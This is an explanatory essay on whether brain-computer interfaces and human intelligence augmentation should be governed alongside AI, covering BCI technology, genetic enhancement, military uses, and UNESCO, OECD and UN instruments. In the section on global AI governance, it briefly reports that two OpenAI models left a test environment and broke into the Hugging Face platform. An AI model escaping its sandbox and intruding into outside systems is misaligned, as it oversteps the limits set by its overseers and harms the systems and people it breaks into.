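# Should brain-computer interfaces and human intelligence augmentation be governed alongside AI at the global level?

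## Brain-computer interfaces, intelligence augmentation and global AI governance

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. BCIs are a type of neurotechnology, which includes any device or procedure that measures, interprets or alters the nervous system. They are also one proposed route to intelligence augmentation, which means raising people's cognitive ability through implants, stimulation, drugs or genetic methods. Most BCI research today aims to help patients who cannot move or speak. Some writers expect that BCIs, or more probably genetic methods, will one day make healthy people far more capable than anyone now alive.

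That expectation links human augmentation to artificial intelligence. Governments have begun, unevenly, to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One worry behind those rules is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. If people could also become much more intelligent, the same international rules might have to cover both AI and augmentation, or there might be good reasons to govern them separately.

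### How a brain-computer interface works

In a BCI that reads the brain, electrodes or other sensors pick up a signal, and software removes noise and extracts the features that carry information. A decoder, often a machine-learning model, matches those features to an intended action, which the system converts into a command for a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. The user sees the result and adjusts, completing a feedback loop. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes this process.

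In one of their examples, the decoder uses a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second that the part of the cortex controlling movement produces at rest. About two seconds before a person moves a hand, that rhythm weakens on the opposite side of the brain. Imagining the movement has a similar effect, so a paralysed person can weaken the rhythm at will, and the decoder can treat the change as an instruction to move a cursor. Another method shows the user several options on a screen, each flashing at its own frequency. The visual cortex responds at the frequency of the option the user is paying attention to, and the decoder identifies the choice from that frequency.

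With both methods, the user produces one of a few signals that the software can tell apart, so neither reads thoughts in the everyday sense. *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, a summary by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) of a conference on neurotechnology and security, says that BCIs currently cannot decode complex thoughts, though it also cites laboratory work that decodes inner speech.

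Advances in AI improve BCIs. Brain signals differ from person to person, so technicians must spend a long time calibrating each device to its user. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) that AI can shorten calibration and make devices faster and more accurate. Some experimental systems also use language models to predict what the user is trying to say.

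Implanted electrodes can deliver current to the brain as well as record its activity, and doctors already use deep brain stimulation for movement disorders and epilepsy, as *Brain–Computer Interfaces in Parkinson's Disease Rehabilitation* notes. UNIDIR describes a device that does both, monitoring the user's attention and stimulating the brain when attention drops. GAO's definition excludes stimulation and covers only technology that lets a person control an external device. A law built on that definition would miss a device that only stimulates, even though stimulation is the more direct way to change how a brain performs.

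Where the sensor sits decides much of what a BCI can do. Jain and colleagues compare the main types:

| Sensor | Position | What it measures | Portable | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | On the scalp | Electrical activity | Yes | Low | High |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy | On the scalp | Blood oxygen | Yes | Low | Low |
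| Magnetoencephalography | Outside the head | Magnetic fields | No | Medium | High |
| Functional MRI | Scanner around the head | Blood oxygen | No | Medium | Low |
| Electrocorticography | On the surface of the brain | Electrical activity | Yes | High | High |
| Intracortical electrodes | Inside brain tissue | Electrical activity | Yes | High | High |

Wearable devices mostly use EEG, which is cheap and needs no surgery, but eye and body movements disturb the signal and its spatial resolution is poor. Sensors inside the skull have a signal-to-noise ratio about a hundred times higher. An electrode in brain tissue can pick up a single neuron firing, while one on the brain's surface records the combined activity of roughly 500,000.

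That precision usually requires surgery to implant electrodes, which carries the risks of a brain operation, and inflammation around the electrodes then limits how long they last. Surgeons can insert one type of implant through a vein in the neck, without opening the skull. Shops already sell wearable devices, such as headbands, earbuds and glasses, that are marketed for tracking sleep or measuring focus. These are weaker than implants, which are available only through hospitals and clinical trials.

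### Other routes to augmentation

Drugs and external brain stimulation are the most familiar alternatives. Nootropics are drugs or supplements that people take to think better, and they act only while they remain in the body. External stimulation passes weak electric currents or magnetic pulses through the skull to change activity in the brain region beneath. Neither approach requires surgery or alters genes.

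Embryo selection affects the next generation. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a score that predicts a trait, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Because the procedure alters no DNA, the gain is limited by the best embryo the couple happens to have. Iterated embryo selection, still a proposal for humans, would overcome this limit by running many rounds of selection in the laboratory within one human generation.

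Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit the change. Raising intelligence this way would be much harder than preventing a disease caused by one faulty gene, because intelligence depends on a great many variants with tiny effects and an editor would have to change a large number of them safely. One version of the idea, called "spell-checking", would remove the harmful mutations that everybody carries.

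How far these technologies could raise intelligence is disputed, and much of the governance argument concerns gains that nobody has yet produced. It helps to distinguish small gains from strong augmentation, which means a gain of about 30 to 50 IQ points. A 30-point gain would take someone from the average IQ of 100 to 130, a score that about two people in a hundred exceed, and a 50-point gain would take them to 150, which fewer than one in two thousand reach.

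### Therapy and enhancement

Implanted BCIs are currently a form of therapy, which restores a lost or impaired function, rather than enhancement, which raises the ability of a healthy person. When GAO reported in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any implanted BCI for sale, and the risks of brain surgery limited clinical trials to people with severe disabilities. UNIDIR still identifies medicine as the main use of neurotechnology as a whole.

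The line matters because much existing law depends on it. The FDA regulates a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Its officials say this covers every implanted BCI. A headband marketed to improve concentration is in a different position, and UNIDIR notes that devices sold directly to consumers go through different safety processes from medical ones. Medical regulators also weigh risk against benefit to a patient. That reasoning may justify brain surgery for someone who cannot speak, but it is hard to see how it would justify the same surgery for a healthy programmer who wants to work faster.

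Yet the difference between treatment and enhancement lies in how a device is used, and the same hardware may serve both. GAO gives the example of an implant that a company develops to move a prosthetic arm but that also lets its owner play a video game. Genetic methods raise the same difficulty, since a clinic that can score embryos for disease risk can, with other data, score them for predicted intelligence. A treaty that restricted the technology would therefore hurt patients, while enforcing one that restricted only enhancement would require determining what people intended to use the technology for.

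### Where the idea came from

Proposals to join human and machine thinking are nearly as old as AI research. The American psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as searching for data, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that computers take over this work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and expected the partnership to last only until then, which might be 10 years or 500.

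The vocabulary of intelligence augmentation comes from the engineer Douglas Engelbart. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines augmenting the intellect as making a person better able to understand and solve complex problems. The four means it names are artifacts, language, methodology and training, all of which lie outside biology. By this definition, an office worker with a chatbot is already augmented, and nearly all AI policy is also augmentation policy. Asking whether to govern AI and augmentation together only makes sense if augmentation is defined more narrowly, as changing the person, and excludes the ordinary use of AI tools. BCIs are hard to classify under this narrower definition, because an implant whose main benefit is quicker access to an AI model is partly a tool.

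The link with superintelligence comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the word for any vastly superior intellect, human or machine. Bostrom listed five paths to it: AI, whole brain emulation (a digital copy of a particular brain), biological cognition, BCIs, and networks and organisations. He did not rank these paths equally, though the list is often remembered that way. *SRG 4* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's reasons for doubting BCIs. Implants carry serious health risks. Eyes, ears and hands are already hard to beat at moving information in and out of the brain. The brain probably also has other bottlenecks that a faster connection would not relieve.

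Bostrom thought genetics more promising, since it might in time produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a September 2014 article in The Conversation, he called enhancing human biology perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He accepted that smarter people would build such machines sooner, but thought this better on balance because more competent people would oversee the transition. Much of the present disagreement is about this trade-off. Those who fear the acceleration will want to restrain augmentation along with AI, while those who trust in the added competence will want to speed augmentation up.

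### Global AI governance in December 2026

The strongest binding rules are European. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers must document their models and publish summaries of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

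The rules also bind any foreign company that supplies the European market. Their weak point is how regulators get information. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped get the law passed, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

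The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on much less. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). The White House did announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026.

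Leaders of AI laboratories have meanwhile made non-binding proposals for restraint. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that legislators require outside testing and let governments block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

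These AI measures consist of a regional law with effects beyond its region, talks between two rivals and a set of voluntary appeals. No worldwide agency can inspect an AI laboratory or order it to stop. Neurotechnology has its own global text, a UNESCO Recommendation of November 2025, which Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes as not legally binding. Any plan to bring human augmentation under the global AI regime has to account for the absence of most of that regime so far.

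### What "alongside" could mean

Governing augmentation alongside AI could mean quite different arrangements. The most ambitious is a single treaty or agency with authority over both fields. It would need one definition of dangerous capability that applies to both data centres and embryo clinics, and governments show little sign of creating such a treaty or agency even for neurotechnology alone. In *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, written for a Geneva science diplomacy foundation, Heilprin (2026) expects coordination on neurotechnology to grow through dialogue, standards and institutional practice rather than a single comprehensive treaty.

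A more modest version would use the same policy tools for AI and augmentation but keep the institutions separate. Governments already restrict exports of sensitive technology and screen investments that might help a rival. They could add brain implants or gene-editing equipment to the lists that cover advanced chips, without claiming that the technologies are equally dangerous. Like the single treaty, this would count as joint governance because it places AI and augmentation under common controls.

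The loosest arrangement would keep the regimes separate but have regulators in each field monitor the other. AI regulators would follow progress in neural decoding, health regulators would follow how AI affects the power of implants and genetic prediction, and each would have a duty to warn the other. This would take few resources and require little commitment, so a person can support it and still reject joint governance.

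Some people would govern AI and human augmentation together, arguing that both could create minds able to overpower everyone else. Others would govern them separately because augmentation, unlike AI, is done to a person with a body and rights. A third group would restrict AI and speed up augmentation, hoping that more capable people could manage AI better.

The choice among them depends largely on facts about the technologies. Strong augmentation might justify a treaty, but small cognitive gains hardly would. Controls designed for an arms race make sense only if there is a security dilemma, in which each state's effort to protect itself makes its rivals feel less safe and pushes them to do the same. How fast augmentation develops and spreads determines how much time governments have to respond. Verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, may be feasible for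 compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) but is much less so for a fertility clinic. Mistakes that people can undo require less caution than lasting ones, and headbands, implants, inherited genes and copied AI models differ in how reversible they are.

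## The case for governing them together with AI

Supporters of joint governance have different reasons for it. Arms-control researchers observe that AI and neurotechnology are merging, so a rule for one part of the system misses the rest. Others fear a sudden cognitive advantage from any source. A limit on AI alone might also push rivals into augmentation, and governments may find it easier to agree on rules while little money is at stake. These arguments are independent of one another, and they support rather different kinds of regime.

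### Convergence

The best-documented argument is an engineering one, that AI and neurotechnology accelerate each other, as UNIDIR describes. AI makes BCIs faster and more accurate, while neurotechnology gives AI developers rich data and lets people work more closely with AI systems. So far, AI's influence on BCIs is easier to see. The influence in the other direction is older but less direct. *Neurotechnologies* (Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi, 2023) points out that AI researchers often model their techniques on the brain's networks, and that AI's need for data now encourages the mass collection of brain recordings. *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* (Jolivet, 2025) goes further and suggests that neuroscience, AI, brain-inspired chips and BCIs could count as "parts of a single effort" to understand, build and merge with general-purpose intelligence.

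Brain-computer interfaces that use AI can inherit its faults. A decoder trained on a narrow group of people may misread everyone else's signals, and a language model that invents facts could produce statements the patient never intended. UNIDIR's *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer for diplomats, concludes that armed forces cannot use neurotechnology responsibly unless they also use AI responsibly. Responsibility is also divided, since different companies under different regulators may supply the electrodes, the decoding software, the network and the connected machine. Speakers at UNIDIR's conference warned that these companies and regulators could all overlook some risks.

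Helbing and Ienca (2024) make the most general version of the argument in *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation*. Their argument covers gene editing, nanotechnology and robotics as well as AI and neurotechnology, and they judge that governance designed for one domain at a time has become ineffective.

That diagnosis is strong, but the proposed remedies are mostly mild. Chavarriaga and colleagues reject "siloed" governance, yet they recommend that people negotiating rules for neurotechnology know about, and coordinate with, the talks on AI, data protection, bioethics and bioweapons. They expect a mixture of treaties, national laws, technical standards and ethical guidance. A single treaty would be a much bigger step, and convergence alone hardly justifies it. AI is also merging with cars, banking and drug design, and few people conclude that one agency should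 regulate them all. The argument is weaker still for embryo selection, because software may improve the genetic prediction, but no AI system is left to regulate once the child is born.

### When a thought gives the order

The argument is strongest for weapons. In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) describes a system in which a soldier opens fire by imagining a hand pushing a button. A similar mechanism lets a paralysed patient move a cursor. Engineers must choose how certain the decoder has to be before the weapon fires. With a low threshold, a passing thought about the button might fire it, while a high threshold makes the soldier wait longer or try again, losing the speed that was the reason for using a BCI.

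This matters because current systems often make errors. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes research at China's Northwestern Polytechnical University in which operators steered drone swarms past obstacles by imagining movements. The researchers reported a success rate of 86.5 per cent, or roughly one failure in seven. They also reported that sensors outside the skull were less than 90 per cent accurate on complex tasks, with response delays of 300 milliseconds.

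Governments have spent years in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons debating how much control a human must keep. UNIDIR asks whether an operator would have enough control if they sent a command by BCI, with no physical action, and a swarm translated it directly into autonomous behaviour. In theory, the technology could strengthen human control, because an operator could take in more information and convey intentions faster. But faster exchange also leaves less time for thought and gives the algorithm more influence, according to UNIDIR's primer. Some machine input might even reach operators without their awareness, so that they could not tell it from their own thoughts. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, worries that soldiers who use such devices could gradually come to reason more like the algorithm.

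Separate regimes could leave a gap here. A lawyer reviewing the weapon would find that a human gave the order, and a medical regulator would find that the implant does not injure its user. Neither would necessarily have checked whether the person made the choice, rather than the decoder or the decision-support software.

Stopping such a system is also difficult. An emergency switch for an invasive BCI must cut it off without harming the user's brain. If captors cannot tell whether a wounded prisoner's implant still works, they may suspect that the prisoner can call in a strike, and treat anyone with an implant as a permanent threat. That would undermine the protection that the law of war gives to people who have surrendered. UNIDIR proposes a switch that the operator can use to deactivate the device, with a reliable third party to confirm that it is off.

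Concern about military neurotechnology predates the current AI boom. Chatham House's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) proposed that people decide in advance where and how far to trust the technology, and that someone remain legally and politically accountable throughout. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) calls for more debate on national and international BCI rules and reports that the United States and China are already field-testing the devices. UNIDIR is more cautious and says most military work is in laboratories and limited trials.

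It is unclear how many weapons would ever work this way. UNIDIR's primer ranks controlling uncrewed vehicles among the most probable military uses of BCIs. Jolivet disagrees about most sea and air drones, because they move through largely empty space where fairly simple AI can steer them. A neural link would add cost and another part that could fail. Fast attack drones will probably need less human involvement over time. Jolivet sees a possible exception for pilots who direct escort drones from a fighter jet, and expects BCIs to matter much more for robots on land.

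Even if Jolivet is too sceptical, the gap has a fairly narrow fix. Negotiators on autonomous weapons could specify what counts as human control when the command comes from a brain signal, and require armies to test the operator, decoder and weapon as one system. That would bring military BCIs into an existing AI discussion without requiring the same negotiators to deal with fertility clinics or memory drugs.

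### Carter and "cognitive sovereignty"

*Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (Carter, 2026) treats convergence as a matter of national security. It defines cognitive sovereignty as a state's or individual's capacity to protect neural processes from unauthorised outside modulation. The paper examines Singapore, whose regulators are unusually capable. If they have left a gap, less capable governments probably have too.

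Carter finds that each Singaporean agency covers one aspect of a BCI. The data-protection law treats brain signals as biometrics, a means of identifying someone. The medical regulator looks for physical injury and malfunction. The cybersecurity agency protects networks and industrial equipment, but not their operators' minds. On Carter's reading, if an attacker used a safe, properly encrypted headset to make its wearer slightly more willing to take risks, none of the three would have a clear duty to act. In a device that both reads and stimulates the brain, a single intrusion could compromise privacy, patient safety and network security at once.

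Carter recommends that legislators make neurodata a protected class of its own, require consent that users can withdraw at any time, and criminalise unauthorised interference with the brain. A dedicated agency would test each device as an attacker might before it went on sale. A "neuro-CERT", modelled on the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, would watch for signs of a coordinated campaign against a population. Carter considers a universal treaty unlikely because the United States and China are deadlocked, and prefers coalitions of small, advanced states. If Singapore aligned its standards with Switzerland and the European Union, manufacturers would probably follow those standards everywhere, since maintaining separate firmware for each market costs too much.

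Carter's evidence is a close reading of statutes and agency mandates, and it includes no case of the attack the framework is meant to stop. Jolivet gives reasons to think that precise manipulation is a long way off. Current stimulation affects millions of cells or more at once, and nobody knows the code that neurons use to communicate. It would be technically much easier for a hacker to injure someone by overstimulating brain tissue. To notice changes in a population's mood, the neuro-CERT would need brain data from that population. Carter acknowledges that treating the mind as infrastructure invites excessive state monitoring.

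The paper is persuasive about the gaps between cyber, medical and data law. It offers less support for a joint regime with AI, because it treats AI mainly as a source of policy ideas. One of those ideas is to adapt to a technology that governments can no longer stop from spreading, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty designed to limit that technology.

### A common cause

The argument from convergence applies only to devices that contain AI. A broader argument would also cover a genetically enhanced scientist who never used a computer. If the danger is that one actor suddenly gains a cognitive advantage nobody else can match, it should not matter whether the advantage comes from a data centre, an implant or a genome. A rule that covered only data centres would not prevent an actor from gaining that advantage through implants or genetic enhancement.

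Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, is the clearest advocate of a single structure on these grounds. In his undated essay *The International Governance of AI*, he assumes that very powerful AI and human cognitive enhancement will both become viable around 2040 to 2060. He argues that because states act selfishly, they will by default race for unassailable power through either technology, and that a war fought with such tools could end humanity. He proposes a global body with two functions. "Steering" means keeping an agreed and regularly revised map of the futures humanity wants and those it wants to avoid. "Transparency" means setting standards for lawful development and detecting anyone who stockpiles the technology or develops it recklessly.

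Faggella acknowledges that united governance may be impossible without a war first, and that transparency may be unattainable, partly because AI is "just code". He also concedes that agreement on which futures to prefer is probably impossible, which is a serious problem because the steering function depends on it.

The common-cause argument is sound up to a point. Nuclear safeguards cover both uranium and plutonium because either can make a bomb. But inspectors do different things at an enrichment plant and at a reactor, so a shared aim need not produce shared controls. The argument also depends on the change being "sudden". Faggella places the arrival of AI and enhancement in the same two decades, but they have not advanced at the same pace. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI laboratories were asking for slower development, while implanted BCIs remained a treatment in clinical trials.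 If enhancement brought only small gains, or took a generation to matter, it would pose a different problem even if its eventual effect were just as large.

### Displacement

The displacement argument is a reconstruction from familiar ideas about arms races, and it has no prominent advocate. If the major powers agreed to cap AI, they would still be rivals and would still benefit from out-thinking each other. Money and talent might then move to technologies the treaty left out, including implants and genetic selection, starting a new race with fewer safeguards. Governing all these technologies together would cover the alternatives before that shift could begin.

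The closest published argument is in UNIDIR's primer, which warns of an "enhancement race" in which states drop ethical and legal limits for fear of falling behind. But the primer also expects competition in military AI to increase the pressure for risky neurotechnology if BCIs prove useful for working alongside AI. Chavarriaga and colleagues similarly suggest that enhancement could be the only way for soldiers to stay relevant as AI speeds up war. In both accounts, armies want augmentation because they have AI, so a cap on AI would reduce the demand for BCIs.

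Displacement therefore requires augmentation to be a substitute for AI. That seems doubtful for BCIs, because much of their military value lies in connecting people to machines. It is more plausible for genetic methods, especially if smarter researchers could find ways around AI limits, but children born through these methods now would not start work until the late 2040s, too late to be much help to a government that wants an alternative to AI this year. American export controls offer a way to test the idea, because they have cut some countries off from advanced AI chips. If displacement occurs, those countries should increase their spending on augmentation faster than comparable countries with free access. Until someone finds that pattern, displacement is a reason to monitor research budgets but a poor basis for a treaty.

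### Acting early

Supporters argue for acting early because governments agree on rules more easily before companies, armies and investors have much to lose. UNIDIR calls the present stage of neurotechnology a rare opportunity for this reason. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026) similarly argues that work on an agreement about artificial general intelligence should start as soon as possible because reaching one will be so difficult.

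Supporters can point to AI as a warning against regulating late. The European Commission gained its strongest powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, long after the companies it supervises had become rich and strategically important. The BCI industry looks younger. Chavarriaga and colleagues recall that Meta dropped its BCI research in 2021 because the path to market was too long, and UNIDIR cites a forecast that the market for brain implants will reach only about 19 million dollars by 2034. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Jolivet's description of "immense" resources going into the field, some of them from people who want to augment the healthy. Governments may therefore have less time to act before the industry becomes powerful than the forecast suggests.

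Starting early does not guarantee success, however. Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons for years when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Jolivet observes that drones developed in that war completely outpaced the talks. By the summer of 2025, some drones were guiding themselves to their targets, and countries were not close to agreeing on a legal framework. Early rules can also be bad. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "neurorights", and critics objected that terms such as "free will" and "mental integrity" were too vague for courts to apply. On a strict reading, protecting mental integrity might stop neurosurgeons from operating.

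Timing is also a problem for joint governance. If agreement is easier when the interests at stake are small, negotiators should deal with neurotechnology before those interests grow. Tying it to AI would draw it into a far more contested negotiation and lose the advantage of an early start.

### What a joint regime might look like

A shared scientific panel would be the easiest part of joint governance to set up, and states might accept it partly because it would have no power to impose limits. Neuroscientists, geneticists and AI researchers would publish regular assessments and flag advances in one field that change the risks in another, such as a decoding model that lets a cheap headset do what previously required surgery. The panel would have supporters, since Chavarriaga and colleagues want continuous monitoring of neurotechnology and UNIDIR wants scientists more closely involved in disarmament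 talks. ITU has already included BCIs in a report on AI standards and is working with the World Health Organization on guidelines for medical BCIs.

A common incident channel would require more of states. The United States and China could widen the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026 to cover incidents such as a hacked military implant or a false neural signal that moves a weapon. UNIDIR suggests that states also voluntarily report any national neurotechnology research of military significance. Armies would be reluctant to disclose classified implants, though they might report an accident that a rival could mistake for an attack.

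The most ambitious design is a treaty that covers any technology producing a specified level of capability. It would suit the common-cause argument and would not go out of date when someone invented a new method. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are a partial model because they prohibit agents according to purpose, and so cover substances that nobody had made when governments signed.

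Cognitive ability is much harder to define in this way. An IQ score ranks a person against other people and has no agreed equivalent for an AI system. If scores worldwide followed the test's own curve, about three and a half million people would already exceed 150, and no government could sensibly treat them as violations, so the treaty would have to limit the gain from an intervention. An examiner could measure the gain from an implant by testing the user with the device on and then off, provided the user cooperated and did not deliberately do badly. A selected or edited embryo has no earlier score, so the examiner could only estimate how a different child might have turned out. Negotiators would also have to choose between capping each person's gain and capping a state's total, since ten thousand people with modest gains might matter more than one with a very large gain. An inspector who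 found a breach could order a company to shut down a model but could not order a person to become less intelligent. In practice the treaty would limit procedures, such as how many embryos a clinic may screen or which implants a surgeon may fit, and it would again need separate rules for each technology.

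## The case for separate rules centred on the person

A second group of writers wants to keep the two fields apart, partly because nobody can order a person to become less intelligent. Augmentation is done to people, who have bodies and legal rights, and medical regulators, human rights courts and data-protection authorities already exist to protect them. These writers think those institutions should govern implants and genetic choices, while AI should have its own rules.

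### People and property

A company that trains an AI model owns it. Its engineers can test the model in thousands of dangerous scenarios, limit who may use it and delete it if it fails, and no legal system treats this as a wrong done to the model. AI regulation relies on that control, since a regulator that blocks a release or orders a shutdown is telling an owner what to do with its property.

Nobody has such control over an augmented person. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) extend to implants the legal principle that nobody can own another person's body or any part of it, which they trace to the abolition of slavery. They argue that once a device works as part of the body, its hardware and software belong to the person in the same sense as an organ does. A manufacturer that kept its property rights could charge a monthly fee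 for mental abilities its customer had come to rely on. A government that listed working implants as controlled items would be claiming similar power over part of a citizen.

Testing an augmented person also differs from testing an AI system. The UN Human Rights Council's *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, says that every neurotechnological intervention on a human should require informed consent that the person can revoke at any time. Any test of an augmented person needs that person's cooperation, which could therefore end at any moment.

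The ownership argument is right that people should not be recalled or have their heads inspected, but it leaves room for rules on equipment and procedures, including rules shared with AI. Governments control plutonium without treating physicists as controlled items. They could likewise control electrodes before surgery, when an implant is still a company's product, or license the clinics that fit it. Software blurs the line between the product and the person, because a manufacturer can go on updating a decoder long after the operation, and Bublitz and colleagues leave open who should have the right to control it.

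The argument is also weaker for genetic methods than for implants, because an embryo, unlike an adult, cannot consent or refuse. A child could still complain later of a botched edit, since the edit was made to the embryo that became that child. A child born through embryo selection has no such complaint, because that child would not exist if the parents had chosen differently. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Rights-based rules are therefore strongest for BCIs and weakest for embryo selection, although genetic methods seem the more likely route to strong augmentation.

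### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which entered into force on 12 November 2025, is the fullest international statement of the person-centred view. UNESCO's 194 member states negotiated it word by word, according to *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2026), a brochure the UK National Commission for UNESCO produced with the Canadian and German commissions.

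It covers devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, from headbands to deep brain stimulators, and the data they produce. It also covers eye movements, heart-rate variability and skin conductance when they are used to infer a mental state. Many national laws are narrower. *Cognitive frontiers* (Radu, 2025) cites research showing that most mental-privacy laws protect only information taken directly from the nervous system. But UNESCO's definition of neurotechnology does not include choosing or editing embryos, so even full compliance would not address genetic augmentation.

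The Recommendation is not binding, but governments can base national policy on it (UN News, 2025). Inside Privacy notes that the EU's AI Act drew partly on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and says the neurotechnology text may also become a starting point for legislation or support the enforcement of existing privacy law.

UNESCO's members neither banned nor endorsed enhancement. Bublitz and colleagues report that it was one of the main points of contention in the negotiations and that members could not resolve it. According to Inside Privacy, UNESCO says governments should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves, along with uses that undermine dignity, identity or equal opportunity. Governments should then draw up guidance on which applications are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict conditions. This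 leaves each country to decide the hardest question, whether a healthy adult may buy a better memory.

The provisions for children are firmer. Healthy children with full cognitive function should not receive neurotechnology to optimise their performance. Medical use is acceptable, as are other well-justified and scientifically proven uses, such as helping a pupil with learning difficulties. Schools should pay attention to mental health and well-being and put less emphasis on marks.

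Any use of these devices at work must be voluntary, with each worker actively opting in and able to opt out. Employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing a device. An employer may not collect brain data outside working hours, and may pass data to outsiders only with the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis. These rules address a weakness of consent, since an employee worried about missing a promotion may agree to wear a headset they would otherwise refuse.

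The brochure has very little about armed forces. It lists the promotion of "peaceful use" among the Recommendation's main characteristics, but its examples of national action cover medicine, consumer products, employment and the treatment of children, and none of them mentions soldiers. The UK National Commission for UNESCO did name military and security use among the risks when it announced the brochure in March 2026.

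UNESCO kept separate instruments for neurotechnology and AI, although it could have combined them. Smedley (2025) notes that its six years of work on neurotechnology were closely tied to its work on AI ethics, and UNESCO is offering governments readiness and impact assessments like those it developed for AI. This is the best working example of separate regimes informing each other. But it is an easy case because neither text is binding, so nobody has had to settle which applies when they conflict.

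### The OECD and the United Nations

UNESCO built on the first international standard in the field, the Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology, which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. Radu counts 39 countries that have adhered to it. Its nine principles include assessing safety, protecting personal brain data and strengthening oversight bodies. The last principle comes closest to a security provision. It commits governments to anticipate and monitor misuse but does not limit what they may build.

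Regional bodies have taken different approaches. In 2023 the Organization of American States published principles that would limit cognitive enhancement to therapeutic uses, which is much stricter than UNESCO's position. The same year, European ministers signed a declaration on neurotechnology that combined respect for rights with the aim of making the EU more competitive and strategically autonomous.

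In an April 2025 resolution, the Human Rights Council instructed its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to draft guidelines for applying existing human rights law to neurotechnology, from design to use. The committee must present them at the Council's 64th session, which should fall in early 2027. The Council holds three regular sessions a year, and the 61st ended in March 2026, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 61st session of the Human Rights Council*. Heilprin describes the early debate as an effort to work out how established principles apply, with no proposal for an entirely new legal regime.

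In an August 2026 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more specific proposal, recommending that states prohibit the coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), the targets include brain-based lie detection and decoders that supposedly read thoughts, intentions or memories. The concern extends to ordinary gadgets. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) explains that a prosecutor might one day use signals from a gaming headset as evidence against its owner.

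This case shows what specialists in rights can contribute. A treaty designed to stop anyone from gaining overwhelming cognitive power would have no reason to cover a defendant's headset, because the headset doesn't give its wearer such power. But this kind of harm requires only the weak consumer devices that people already own, so it could happen long before strong augmentation is possible.

### Chile and the dispute over neurorights

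Advocates of "neurorights" argue that guidance is not enough and that people need new legal rights over their brains. Chile has gone furthest in granting them. Its 2021 constitutional amendment protects "cerebral activity and its data". In August 2023 the Supreme Court applied this protection in favour of Guido Girardi, a former senator, and ordered Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, to delete all the brain data it had collected from him.

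The ruling partly answers the complaint that such rights are too vague to use, since a court did use one. But the case was easy, because deletion is a familiar remedy in data-protection law and the judges did not have to decide what a device does to someone's free will. The ruling therefore gives little help to a judge who must decide a case about a stimulator that makes its wearer a little more trusting.

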